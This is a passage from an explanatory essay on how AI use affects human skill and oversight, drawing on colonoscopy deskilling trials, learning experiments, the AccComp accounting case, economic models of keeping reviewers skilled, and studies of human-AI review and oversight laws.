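Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors instead moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The study didn't measure whether they improved at these tasks. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the Polish study's researchers wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, likewise found that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

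### Trials that found no deskilling

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers expected the doctors' detection rates to improve with AI and stay higher after the doctors stopped using it.

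Neither group of doctors showed a lasting change. The less experienced doctors found more while using the AI, but their later results without it were about the same as their first ones after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6 with more than 1,000 and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
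| Unaided examinations compared | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Use of AI at the time of the second measurement | On other days | None |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

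Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after AI is removed, as one would expect if the cause were lower effort. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but less so for one that uses it every day and loses access for an afternoon.

The trials also counted different things. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and not every polyp is an adenoma. The Norwegian doctors judged polyp size by eye during the examination, and their measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones.

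The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a decline among experienced doctors, because its confidence interval for them includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and the researchers suspect that some disliked using it. Doctors who pay little attention to an aid are unlikely to become dependent on it.

Less experienced doctors were still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last, and their normal improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. A control group of similar doctors who never used AI would have shown how much improvement to expect. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

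A longer study from Japan, in which Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, also found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

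Doctors who use AI during colonoscopy may keep a good detection rate while getting worse at finding dangerous growths. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. One possible reason is that the AI draws attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. But the study did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI may have had more cancers to begin with.

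Some AI could teach doctors instead of replacing their judgement. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, studied software that helps a doctor tell by eye what kind of polyp she has found. They argue that doctors may learn from its immediate feedback. This could work if the doctor makes her own guess first and the software is usually right.

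The colonoscopy studies are consistent with some doctors searching less thoroughly during a period when they also use AI, but they don't establish that AI causes lasting deskilling. To test this, a hospital could randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it for a year, then measure how both groups perform without AI on the first day after that year and again a few months later.

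### Learning with AI

A worker who has only ever done a job with AI may never acquire the skill to do it alone. In an experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, ready-made code for running several jobs at once. None of the programmers knew Trio beforehand. Some had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

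The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to review an agent's work. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which may be why they learned more.

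Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code or do their debugging scored below 40% on average. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then asked questions until they understood it, scored 65% or more. Programmers who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves were also among the fastest. Each group had two to seven people. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked questions may have been more curious to begin with.

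The programmers took the quiz right after a short task, so it can't show what they would have known after a year on the job. But Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious reason to want this result.

In a larger experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group used only their books and notes, a second also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutoring version. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and a teacher-supplied list of common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

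The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Many had simply asked it for the answers. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so their large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. A manager who judged trainees by their work with AI would have thought both groups were learning much faster than usual.

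Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Workers may make the same mistake and see no reason to change how they use AI until they have to work without it.

### Workers who did better during outages

Using AI can also make people better at a job, even when the AI stops working. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers, many of whom received an AI system that suggested replies during customer chats, which they could send, edit or ignore. Workers with the system resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

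The AI system sometimes went down, which let the researchers see how workers did their ordinary work without it. During these outages, workers who had used the AI for some time still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. Those who had followed its suggestions more closely kept more of the gain. The most likely explanation is that they had learned from the suggestions, which reflected the habits of the company's best workers.

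Differences between the tasks could explain why this result seems to contradict the school experiment. A customer-service worker sees a good example reply when she needs one, then meets a similar problem again within days. She also has to read the reply and continue the conversation herself. A student who copies an answer skips the reasoning that the exam will test. An AI agent that resolves a customer's problem from start to finish would give the worker much less to learn from than a system that suggests replies.

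The outage result mainly measures speed, and a worker could become faster at common problems while losing the ability to solve unusual ones. Most of the gains went to people with little experience, so the study is better evidence about learning than about whether experts lose their skill. The outages also came within months of the workers receiving the AI, so the result doesn't show the effects of depending on it for years.

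### Will fewer junior jobs mean fewer experts?

People can't learn at work if nobody hires them. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, are those with tasks that AI can do or help with. A year earlier, they had estimated the relative decline at 13%, using payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers.

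The 19% figure is a relative gap, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of these jobs. The gap can widen because young people's employment falls in exposed jobs or because it rises in others. The researchers found no widespread displacement of workers, and older workers in the same occupations have not suffered a similar decline.

In another study, from 2025, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum examined résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. After early 2023, firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior workers relative to firms that didn't, while their senior employment kept growing. Most of the difference came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. But firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners.

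Recent graduates' difficulties in finding work may have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, when borrowing was cheap, and then cut back as interest rates rose. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in those companies. Unemployment among recent American graduates was also already above the national rate before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI can't have caused all of their difficulties.

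The economists Lambert and Schindler point to remote work as another possible explanation. Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, so a study could mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. Beginners often learn by sitting near experienced colleagues and asking them questions. If that is harder to do remotely, companies may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking only at jobs that AI can do and comparing those that require people to be on site with those that don't.

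If the decline in junior jobs continues, it will take years to affect the supply of experts. Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and a junior takes eight years to become senior. If the company starts hiring 19% fewer juniors, it will still have enough senior engineers for the first eight years. After that, about eight juniors a year will become senior instead of ten. After another eight years, the company will have about 89 senior engineers, and in the long run 81.

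This calculation assumes that the company will still need 100 senior engineers, that it can't hire them elsewhere, and that each junior learns as much as before. If AI lets 80 engineers do the work of 100, the company will have enough in ordinary times but may be short during an AI outage. The young people it didn't hire might also enter the profession a few years later, which would delay the supply of experts but reduce it less.

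Junior workers can also lose training without losing their jobs, so job counts can miss the loss. In research published in 2019, Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, observed surgical trainees at American hospitals that had introduced robots. In traditional operations, the senior surgeon needed help, so trainees practised on real patients. With a robot, the surgeon could do nearly everything alone, and most trainees spent their time watching. The few who became skilled did so largely by practising on simulators, studying videos and finding operations where nobody supervised them closely. The hospitals had as many trainees as before, and most of them qualified, but many had learned little about operating with the robot.

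## Why a company may keep too little human skill

Employers decide how much practice to give surgical trainees who only watch a robot operate, and may have sensible reasons to pay for less than an emergency would require. An accounting firm in Northern Europe discovered how little skill it had kept only after it withdrew its own software.

### What the accountants could no longer do

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls the firm AccComp. It has nearly 1,000 employees, some of whom keep the books of other companies. These clients own buildings, vehicles and machines that lose value every year, and accountants have to record this loss, called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax, so someone has to track the difference from year to year. The official rules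 give little practical guidance, and accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

In 2008 AccComp began using a program that did most of this work for its accountants. They entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and laid them out like the official tax form. It was so reliable that, as one experienced accountant said, "you didn't have to think about anything at all."

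This reliability hid the loss of skill. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports but now rarely did, and when it did, the program supplied answers that accountants could paste into their replies. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom looked. They had stopped checking the reports, though they remained legally responsible for them. AccComp sent one accountant to outside courses to keep up with the rules and teach the others. It encouraged the rest to attend but didn't require them to, and it never tested what they knew.

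In 2015 managers decided to move all accounting to a single system, which had no special functions for these assets. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old program, and the accountants didn't fully realise it either. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that the accountants couldn't say which features they needed, because they didn't know everything the program had been doing. For example, it had allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax reports. After the change nobody did this, and nobody noticed for months. The accountant who had kept up with the rules left soon after the decision.

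AccComp learned of the problem when clients and the tax office asked why its balance sheets didn't match. It had to hire consultants from the company that sold the old program, who traced the missing entries and corrected the reports. The accountants then had to relearn the work by studying the law and old client records, and by working out the program's method from its spreadsheets. Managers made training compulsory and had the staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

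The case is good evidence that a firm can lose track of what its software does, but weaker evidence of how fast accountants forget how to do the work. The researchers relied on interviews, mostly about past events, and only four of the employees they interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had tested these employees before the firm introduced the program, and at least one had no skill to lose because she had never done the work by hand.

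AccComp may also not have been wrong to let its accountants lose the skill. The program had saved them time for seven years, and repairing the loss was unpleasant but possible. A manager told the researchers that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the right choice.

### Why a better checker can leave less skill

A firm can end up with very little human skill even if its managers foresee the loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a firm in which people and an automated checker look for errors in the same work. The managers know that skill fades and that the checker sometimes stops working, and they bear the full harm of every missed error. They choose the amount of practice and training that minimizes the sum of its cost and the expected harm.

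The model adds up three sources of evidence: what anyone could see without special training, the reviewers' skill and the checker. It measures each in units of *d′* squared, where *d′* is the sensitivity index described earlier. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, then

detection rate = Φ(√(basic evidence + skill + checker) − 1.645)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. Basic evidence has a value of 0.25, and the three checkers that Gan and Gan compare have values of 2.25, 6.25 and 16.

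Suppose the reviewers have 2 units of skill. This skill raises detection from 47% to 68% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.6% with the best. When no checker is working, it raises detection from 13% to 44%. A better checker therefore makes skill less useful on ordinary days, but not during a breakdown. Practice costs the same either way, so the firm with the better checker pays for less of it.

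Gan and Gan simulated what each firm would do over many periods. The table shows detection after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

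When the best checker fails, the firm's reviewers do only a little better than people with no special training. The firm starts retraining immediately, so most of the danger comes early in the breakdown.

This firm has chosen well by its own standard. Over many working periods and breakdowns, it misses 8.8% of all errors, compared with 15.0% for the firm with the weakest checker. But during breakdowns it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other firm.

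These percentages come from a model, not from measurements of real firms. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, including a loss of 15% of skill per period and a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time. If breakdowns were rarer, the firm would have less reason to prepare for them. The result also depends on the checker replacing what a person would have contributed. A tool that shows evidence that only an expert can interpret might make skill more valuable.

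A proposed test of the idea is to give teams a checker in random order and measure over time how well each team works without it. AccComp fits the prediction in one respect, because a very reliable program left little reason to practise. But its managers didn't foresee the loss of skill, so the careful planning assumed in the model can't explain their choice.

### Why a promise to retrain is not enough

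A firm might accept a low level of skill because it plans to retrain people when the checker fails. But training takes time to help, and the existing skill continues to fade in the meantime. If no other training is already under way, the firm needs

starting skill = required skill ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1)

where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before new training helps.

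Suppose the firm needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and has to wait four periods for training to help. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, all below the requirement. To meet the requirement until training helps, it needs to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. Its skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1 over those three periods.

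The same arithmetic applies to staff numbers. A firm that needs 100 qualified reviewers, loses 10% of them each quarter and takes a year to train new ones would have to employ about 137 when the breakdown begins. At a loss of 20% each quarter, it would have to employ about 195. Resignations reduce a firm's skill just as forgetting does. AccComp, for example, lost its best-informed accountant when it needed that person most.

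The starting level can be lower if some trainees are nearly ready or if people regain skill by working by hand during the breakdown. A breakdown that ends after two periods also needs only two periods of cover.

A firm can use the formula only if it knows how fast it loses skill, which is hard to measure. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show that the firm with the intermediate checker falls far short of catching 90% of errors unaided. The same test couldn't reliably detect the skill the firm would lose in one period without practice. Managers could therefore test their reviewers regularly and still miss a slow decline, unless they used more cases or compared results over a longer time.

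### The lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

Suppose keeping a team in practice costs $100,000 a year, and the team would prevent $5 million of harm if the checker broke down. With a 1% chance of a breakdown each year, the team would prevent $50,000 of harm a year on average, so a firm that minimises expected cost would disband it. With a 5% chance, the team would prevent $250,000, and the firm would keep it. But if the firm must be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails, it may need the team in both cases.

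Gan and Gan estimate the cost of guaranteeing 50% detection. If all three firms start with the same moderate level of skill, the guarantee adds no cost for the two with weaker checkers, because they already plan to keep enough skill to meet it. It raises the total cost of the firm with the best checker by about 15%, an increase equal to only about a fifth of what the firm saves by having that checker instead of the intermediate one. A company in this position could afford both the better checker and the reserve of skill, but it would have no financial reason to keep the reserve.

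With a guaranteed minimum of practice, managers also don't have to estimate the chance of a rare breakdown, which they can seldom tell from their own records. Their estimate may be badly wrong if errors and breakdowns have a common cause, such as a software update that introduces new errors and disables the checker at the same time. But a minimum is wasteful if the errors do little harm, because the practice may cost more than the harm it prevents.

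Managers can't use average uptime alone to decide how much skill to keep, because the length of breakdowns also matters. Two checkers might each be out of action 20% of the time, one through short random failures and the other through long breakdowns. In the model, a firm with no skill gains more from its first unit of skill during a long breakdown than during a short failure, since the checker will probably still be down in the next period. While the checker prone to long breakdowns is working, though, it will probably keep working, so the firm gains less from that first unit and has less reason to prepare.

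So far, the model has assumed that the firm bears all the harm from its mistakes. A firm that bears only part of the harm keeps less skill, because it pays for all the practice but gets only part of the benefit. In the model, a firm that has the intermediate checker and bears 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter of the skill it would keep if it bore all the harm. When the checker first fails, the firm catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. Real firms often share the harm with others. When PocketOS lost its database, for example, car rental firms and their customers also suffered.

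Laws that make companies pay for more of the harm would give them a reason to keep more skill. But in the model, the firm that catches only 21.5% of errors already bears all the harm. Even if courts could make companies pay for all of it, liability alone wouldn't guarantee a minimum level of skill in a breakdown.

### Which workers stay in practice

A firm must also choose which workers should keep practicing their skills. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model this choice for workers who perform worse than the AI when it is working. Involving these workers reduces current output but builds skill that the firm may need if the AI fails later.

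If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled. An hour of practice improves their skill more because they have the most to learn, and raising their skill adds less to the firm's wage bill. The firm wants everyone to be good enough to take over from the AI but has no reason to pay for more skill than that. If it wants each worker to be able to do half the tasks correctly without AI, it would give the most practice to someone who can do 30% and might give none to someone who can do 70%, even though that person's skill will decline. The best workers could therefore lose the most skill under a policy that makes sense for the firm.

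This can change if workers are free to change employers. Singh and colleagues assume that firms pay the same market wage for the same skill, so they compete for staff by offering jobs that build it. Extra skill is worth most in the labour market to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, and the firm loses little output by involving them. The firm may then give the most practice to these workers instead of the least skilled. But workers who leave take their skill with them. If workers give little weight to how much a job will teach them when they choose it, the firm invests less in skill than it would if nobody could leave.

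Better AI can change how much practice a firm gives its workers, depending on how the AI improves and whether workers can leave. If workers can't leave, the firm gives them less practice when the AI fails less often, because it needs them less. It has no reason to change the amount if the AI does better work but fails just as often. If workers can leave, better AI output can lead firms to offer more practice, because workers have more to learn from it, while greater reliability can lead firms to offer either more or less.

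Gan and Gan reach a different conclusion about better AI because the reviewers in their model help find errors even while the checker is working. In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm values workers' skill only when the AI fails, unless the firm also needs to attract staff. The better model for a given workplace therefore depends partly on whether people still contribute while the AI is working. People at AccComp contributed little, since they sent off the program's reports unchecked.

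A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to preserve, because workers get fewer chances to do the job themselves. With the learning and forgetting rates in the paper's numerical example, a worker has to take part in about 57% of the work to keep the same skill when the AI fails 45% of the time, and about 92% when it fails 5% of the time. At 92%, the firm has given up much of the benefit of automation.

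Singh and colleagues present a two-period theoretical model without data from real firms. They cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. These are leaders' impressions, but they suggest that some companies keep reducing workers' practice despite knowing the risk.

### When a small reserve is reasonable

A company doesn't need many skilled people if it has another way to prevent harm when its AI fails. A second checker can be enough if it finds the same errors and doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, as with the layers of protection in a chemical plant.

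Some work can also wait until the checker is running again. A company can hold back a new website feature for a week, but a hospital can't postpone every urgent scan. If only some of the work can wait, reviewers can hold back anything that looks slightly suspicious. In the model, if the firm with the best checker lets reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 21.5%. This requires no extra skill, but the firm has to delay or recheck four times as much sound work.

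Outside experts can replace a company's own reserve of skilled staff if they arrive in time. AccComp's consultants corrected its reports before the tax office imposed any penalty. But they came from the program's vendor, so AccComp might have had nobody to call if the vendor had closed. Outside experts may also be too busy to help if many companies rely on the same AI supplier and it fails.

All these alternatives depend on someone noticing the failure. Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker regularly on new cases from current work, since it can become less accurate without breaking down. At AccComp, the missing entries accumulated for months before anyone asked for help.

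## When a human in the loop reduces errors and when it does not

Paying to keep reviewers skilled makes sense only if their reviews prevent more harm than they cause. In many experiments, people working with an AI system did worse than the system did alone, even though a reviewer can in principle accept whatever the AI gets right and correct whatever it gets wrong.

### What a second check can add

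Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 insurance claims a month and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer who checks every claim independently and misses 20% of the errors leaves 40 uncorrected. If she instead accepts the AI's decision on 80% of the claims without reading them, she lets through all 160 errors in those claims and 8 of the 40 errors in the claims she reads, leaving 168. The company still has a human in the loop for every claim, but she removes only 16% of the errors instead of 80%.

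Having a reviewer read every claim doesn't guarantee the better result. If the AI's mistakes are mostly in claims that also confuse people, the reviewer might miss 60% of those mistakes, which would leave 1.2% of claims wrong.

The calculation also assumes that she never changes a correct decision. If she wrongly changes 2% of the 9,800 correct ones, she adds 196 errors to the 40 she missed, for a total of 236, which is more than the AI made alone. She reduces errors overall only if she wrongly changes fewer than 160 correct decisions, or about 1.6%. This limit is lower when the AI is more accurate. If the AI got only 0.5% of claims wrong, she could correct 40 errors and would have to wrongly change less than about 0.4% of the correct decisions.

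### The arguments for keeping a person

Defenders of human review argue that people make different errors from machines, know things the machine doesn't, can improvise, and can stop a process that is going wrong. They also want someone to answer for the result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives similar reasons for oversight in medicine, education and the courts.

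People and AI make different errors, but this helps only if the person can tell which of them is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, and the results differed greatly between tasks. The last column below adds a calculation of how often at least one of the two would be right if their errors were independent.

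| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

A person who always knew which answer to trust would reach the figure in the last column. Participants came close to it with the birds but did worse than the AI with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

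Knowledge of context has helped staff catch an algorithm's errors in at least one real workplace. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home, and staff use its score when they decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues found in 2020 that staff, who could compare the score with the caller's report and the family's history, overrode many of the scores that a technical fault had made wrong.

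But extra knowledge doesn't always lead to better decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often detained defendants before trial when a risk score recommended release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The racial difference suggests that discretion can add bias as well as knowledge. The additional detentions weren't necessarily mistakes, though, since a judge may know of a danger that the score leaves out.

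The AWS engineers had hours to improvise a repair, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute to bring their aircraft under control. People's ability to improvise is therefore a good reason to keep staff who can repair a system when there is time to do so. It's a weaker reason to have someone approve each of the system's decisions, because approving routine work doesn't train people to handle an emergency.

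Giving operators the power to stop a process is useful if stopping is safe and they know they are allowed to do it. At Yokkaichi, several operators phoned to ask whether they could switch off the AI, so at least some were unsure. When a simple measurement shows that something is wrong, an automatic shutdown is faster than a person and isn't affected by fatigue. People help most when the task is to judge whether an unusual action is a mistake.

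### Experiments with people and AI together

For their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched more than 5,000 papers for experiments that measured how well people, AI and the two together did the same task. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 results. To combine them, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages expressed in standard deviations. A positive value means people with AI did better than the alternative.

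Most of these experiments used AI systems much older than today's, often programs that only sorted images or predicted outcomes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
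| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results used in the comparison with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but a company that cared only about measured performance would have done better with the stronger of the two working alone. The effect varied widely with which one was stronger. In the 2024 analysis, people with AI scored 0.46 above the better of the two when people were stronger, and 0.54 below it when the AI was. This fits the insurance example, in which a more accurate AI is harder to improve.

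The type of task mattered too. On decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination lost 0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it gained 0.19. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. Approving or rejecting an AI agent's action is a decision task, the type on which the combination did worse.

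Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a somewhat harsh test. Researchers know which one was better only after the experiment, and its result may have been partly luck. A company choosing in advance may pick the wrong one. The experiments also measured average performance, so they provide little evidence about whether people prevent the rare errors that cause disasters.

The 2026 analysis has weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, though the remaining loss is still unlikely to be due to chance. The averages also combine many AI models. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish,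 so it probably covers few tests of the newest models.

A trial with doctors shows that access to a stronger system isn't enough if people don't recognise that its answers are better. Margondai and colleagues report that doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is from 2023, and the doctors could ignore it, so the trial doesn't show how well they would review its diagnoses.

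### Requiring proof that oversight works

Governments often require human oversight without checking whether it works. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. An agency can satisfy many rules against fully automated decisions by having an employee approve every output unread. Requirements for meaningful input are meant to prevent this, but Green found that none of the documents containing them precisely defined "meaningful". They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, be free to disagree with it and consider other information.

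Green argues that even these conditions don't reliably improve decisions. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more when it is wrong. Police in London could reject a live facial recognition system's suggested matches, yet they judged matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

Green also objects that oversight requirements make it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they have reason to distrust. His example is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The state's supreme court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, because they could also disregard them. It upheld the defendant's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, since courts have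 no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and the court's doubts still apply if the scores do change sentences.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, not simply remove the human reviewer. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Researchers would test the oversight first with ordinary people, then with the officials who would do it. The agency would publish the results, need approval for the plan from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the oversight afterwards. For decisions that need little discretion, Green would rely mostly on a trustworthy algorithm, since too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

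His survey covers what the policies require, not what happened under them, and most of the studies he cites predate today's AI systems. The demand for proof doesn't depend on those studies, because a company can run its own test. If it plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 80, the margin of error on that catch rate is about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish reviewers who catch most errors from those who approve nearly everything. But a short test can't show whether they will still be reading carefully after a year.

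### Who takes the blame

A human reviewer also gives the public someone to hold responsible, which can be unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame the nearest human operator for an accident that the operator had little control over. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

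One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that helped carry away the reactor's heat. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure, but it stuck open and let cooling water drain out.

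The operators had no direct reading of how much cooling water was left. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this explanation draws attention away from the people who designed a misleading control room and the managers who kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

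Elish sees the same pattern in the Tempe crash. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. The operator later pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company. But she had broken a rule against using her phone, so she had more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island did.

A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish studied public perceptions of blame more than court decisions. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians had typed the commands, but the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before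 the accidents became widely known.

Wanting someone to be answerable is therefore a poor reason to add a reviewer. A company can hold the manager who approved the AI system responsible without making anyone sign each of its decisions. Responsibility may still make reviewers more careful. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt less responsible made more errors. But more care can only prevent errors that reviewers are able to catch.

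### How defenders of oversight reply

Vaccaro and colleagues don't conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea. In most of the decision experiments they analysed in 2024, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. In those, the combination gained 0.22 over the better of the person or the AI alone, but with only four results this could easily be luck. Dividing the work was also associated with better results in the 2026 analysis. However, the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested so many factors that some would look important by chance.

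Another reply is that oversight fails because companies don't give reviewers what they need. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions and the motivation to do the job well. Reviewers often lack the time to use that knowledge. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops explored what reviewers want from their software and didn't test whether better working conditions would help them catch more errors.

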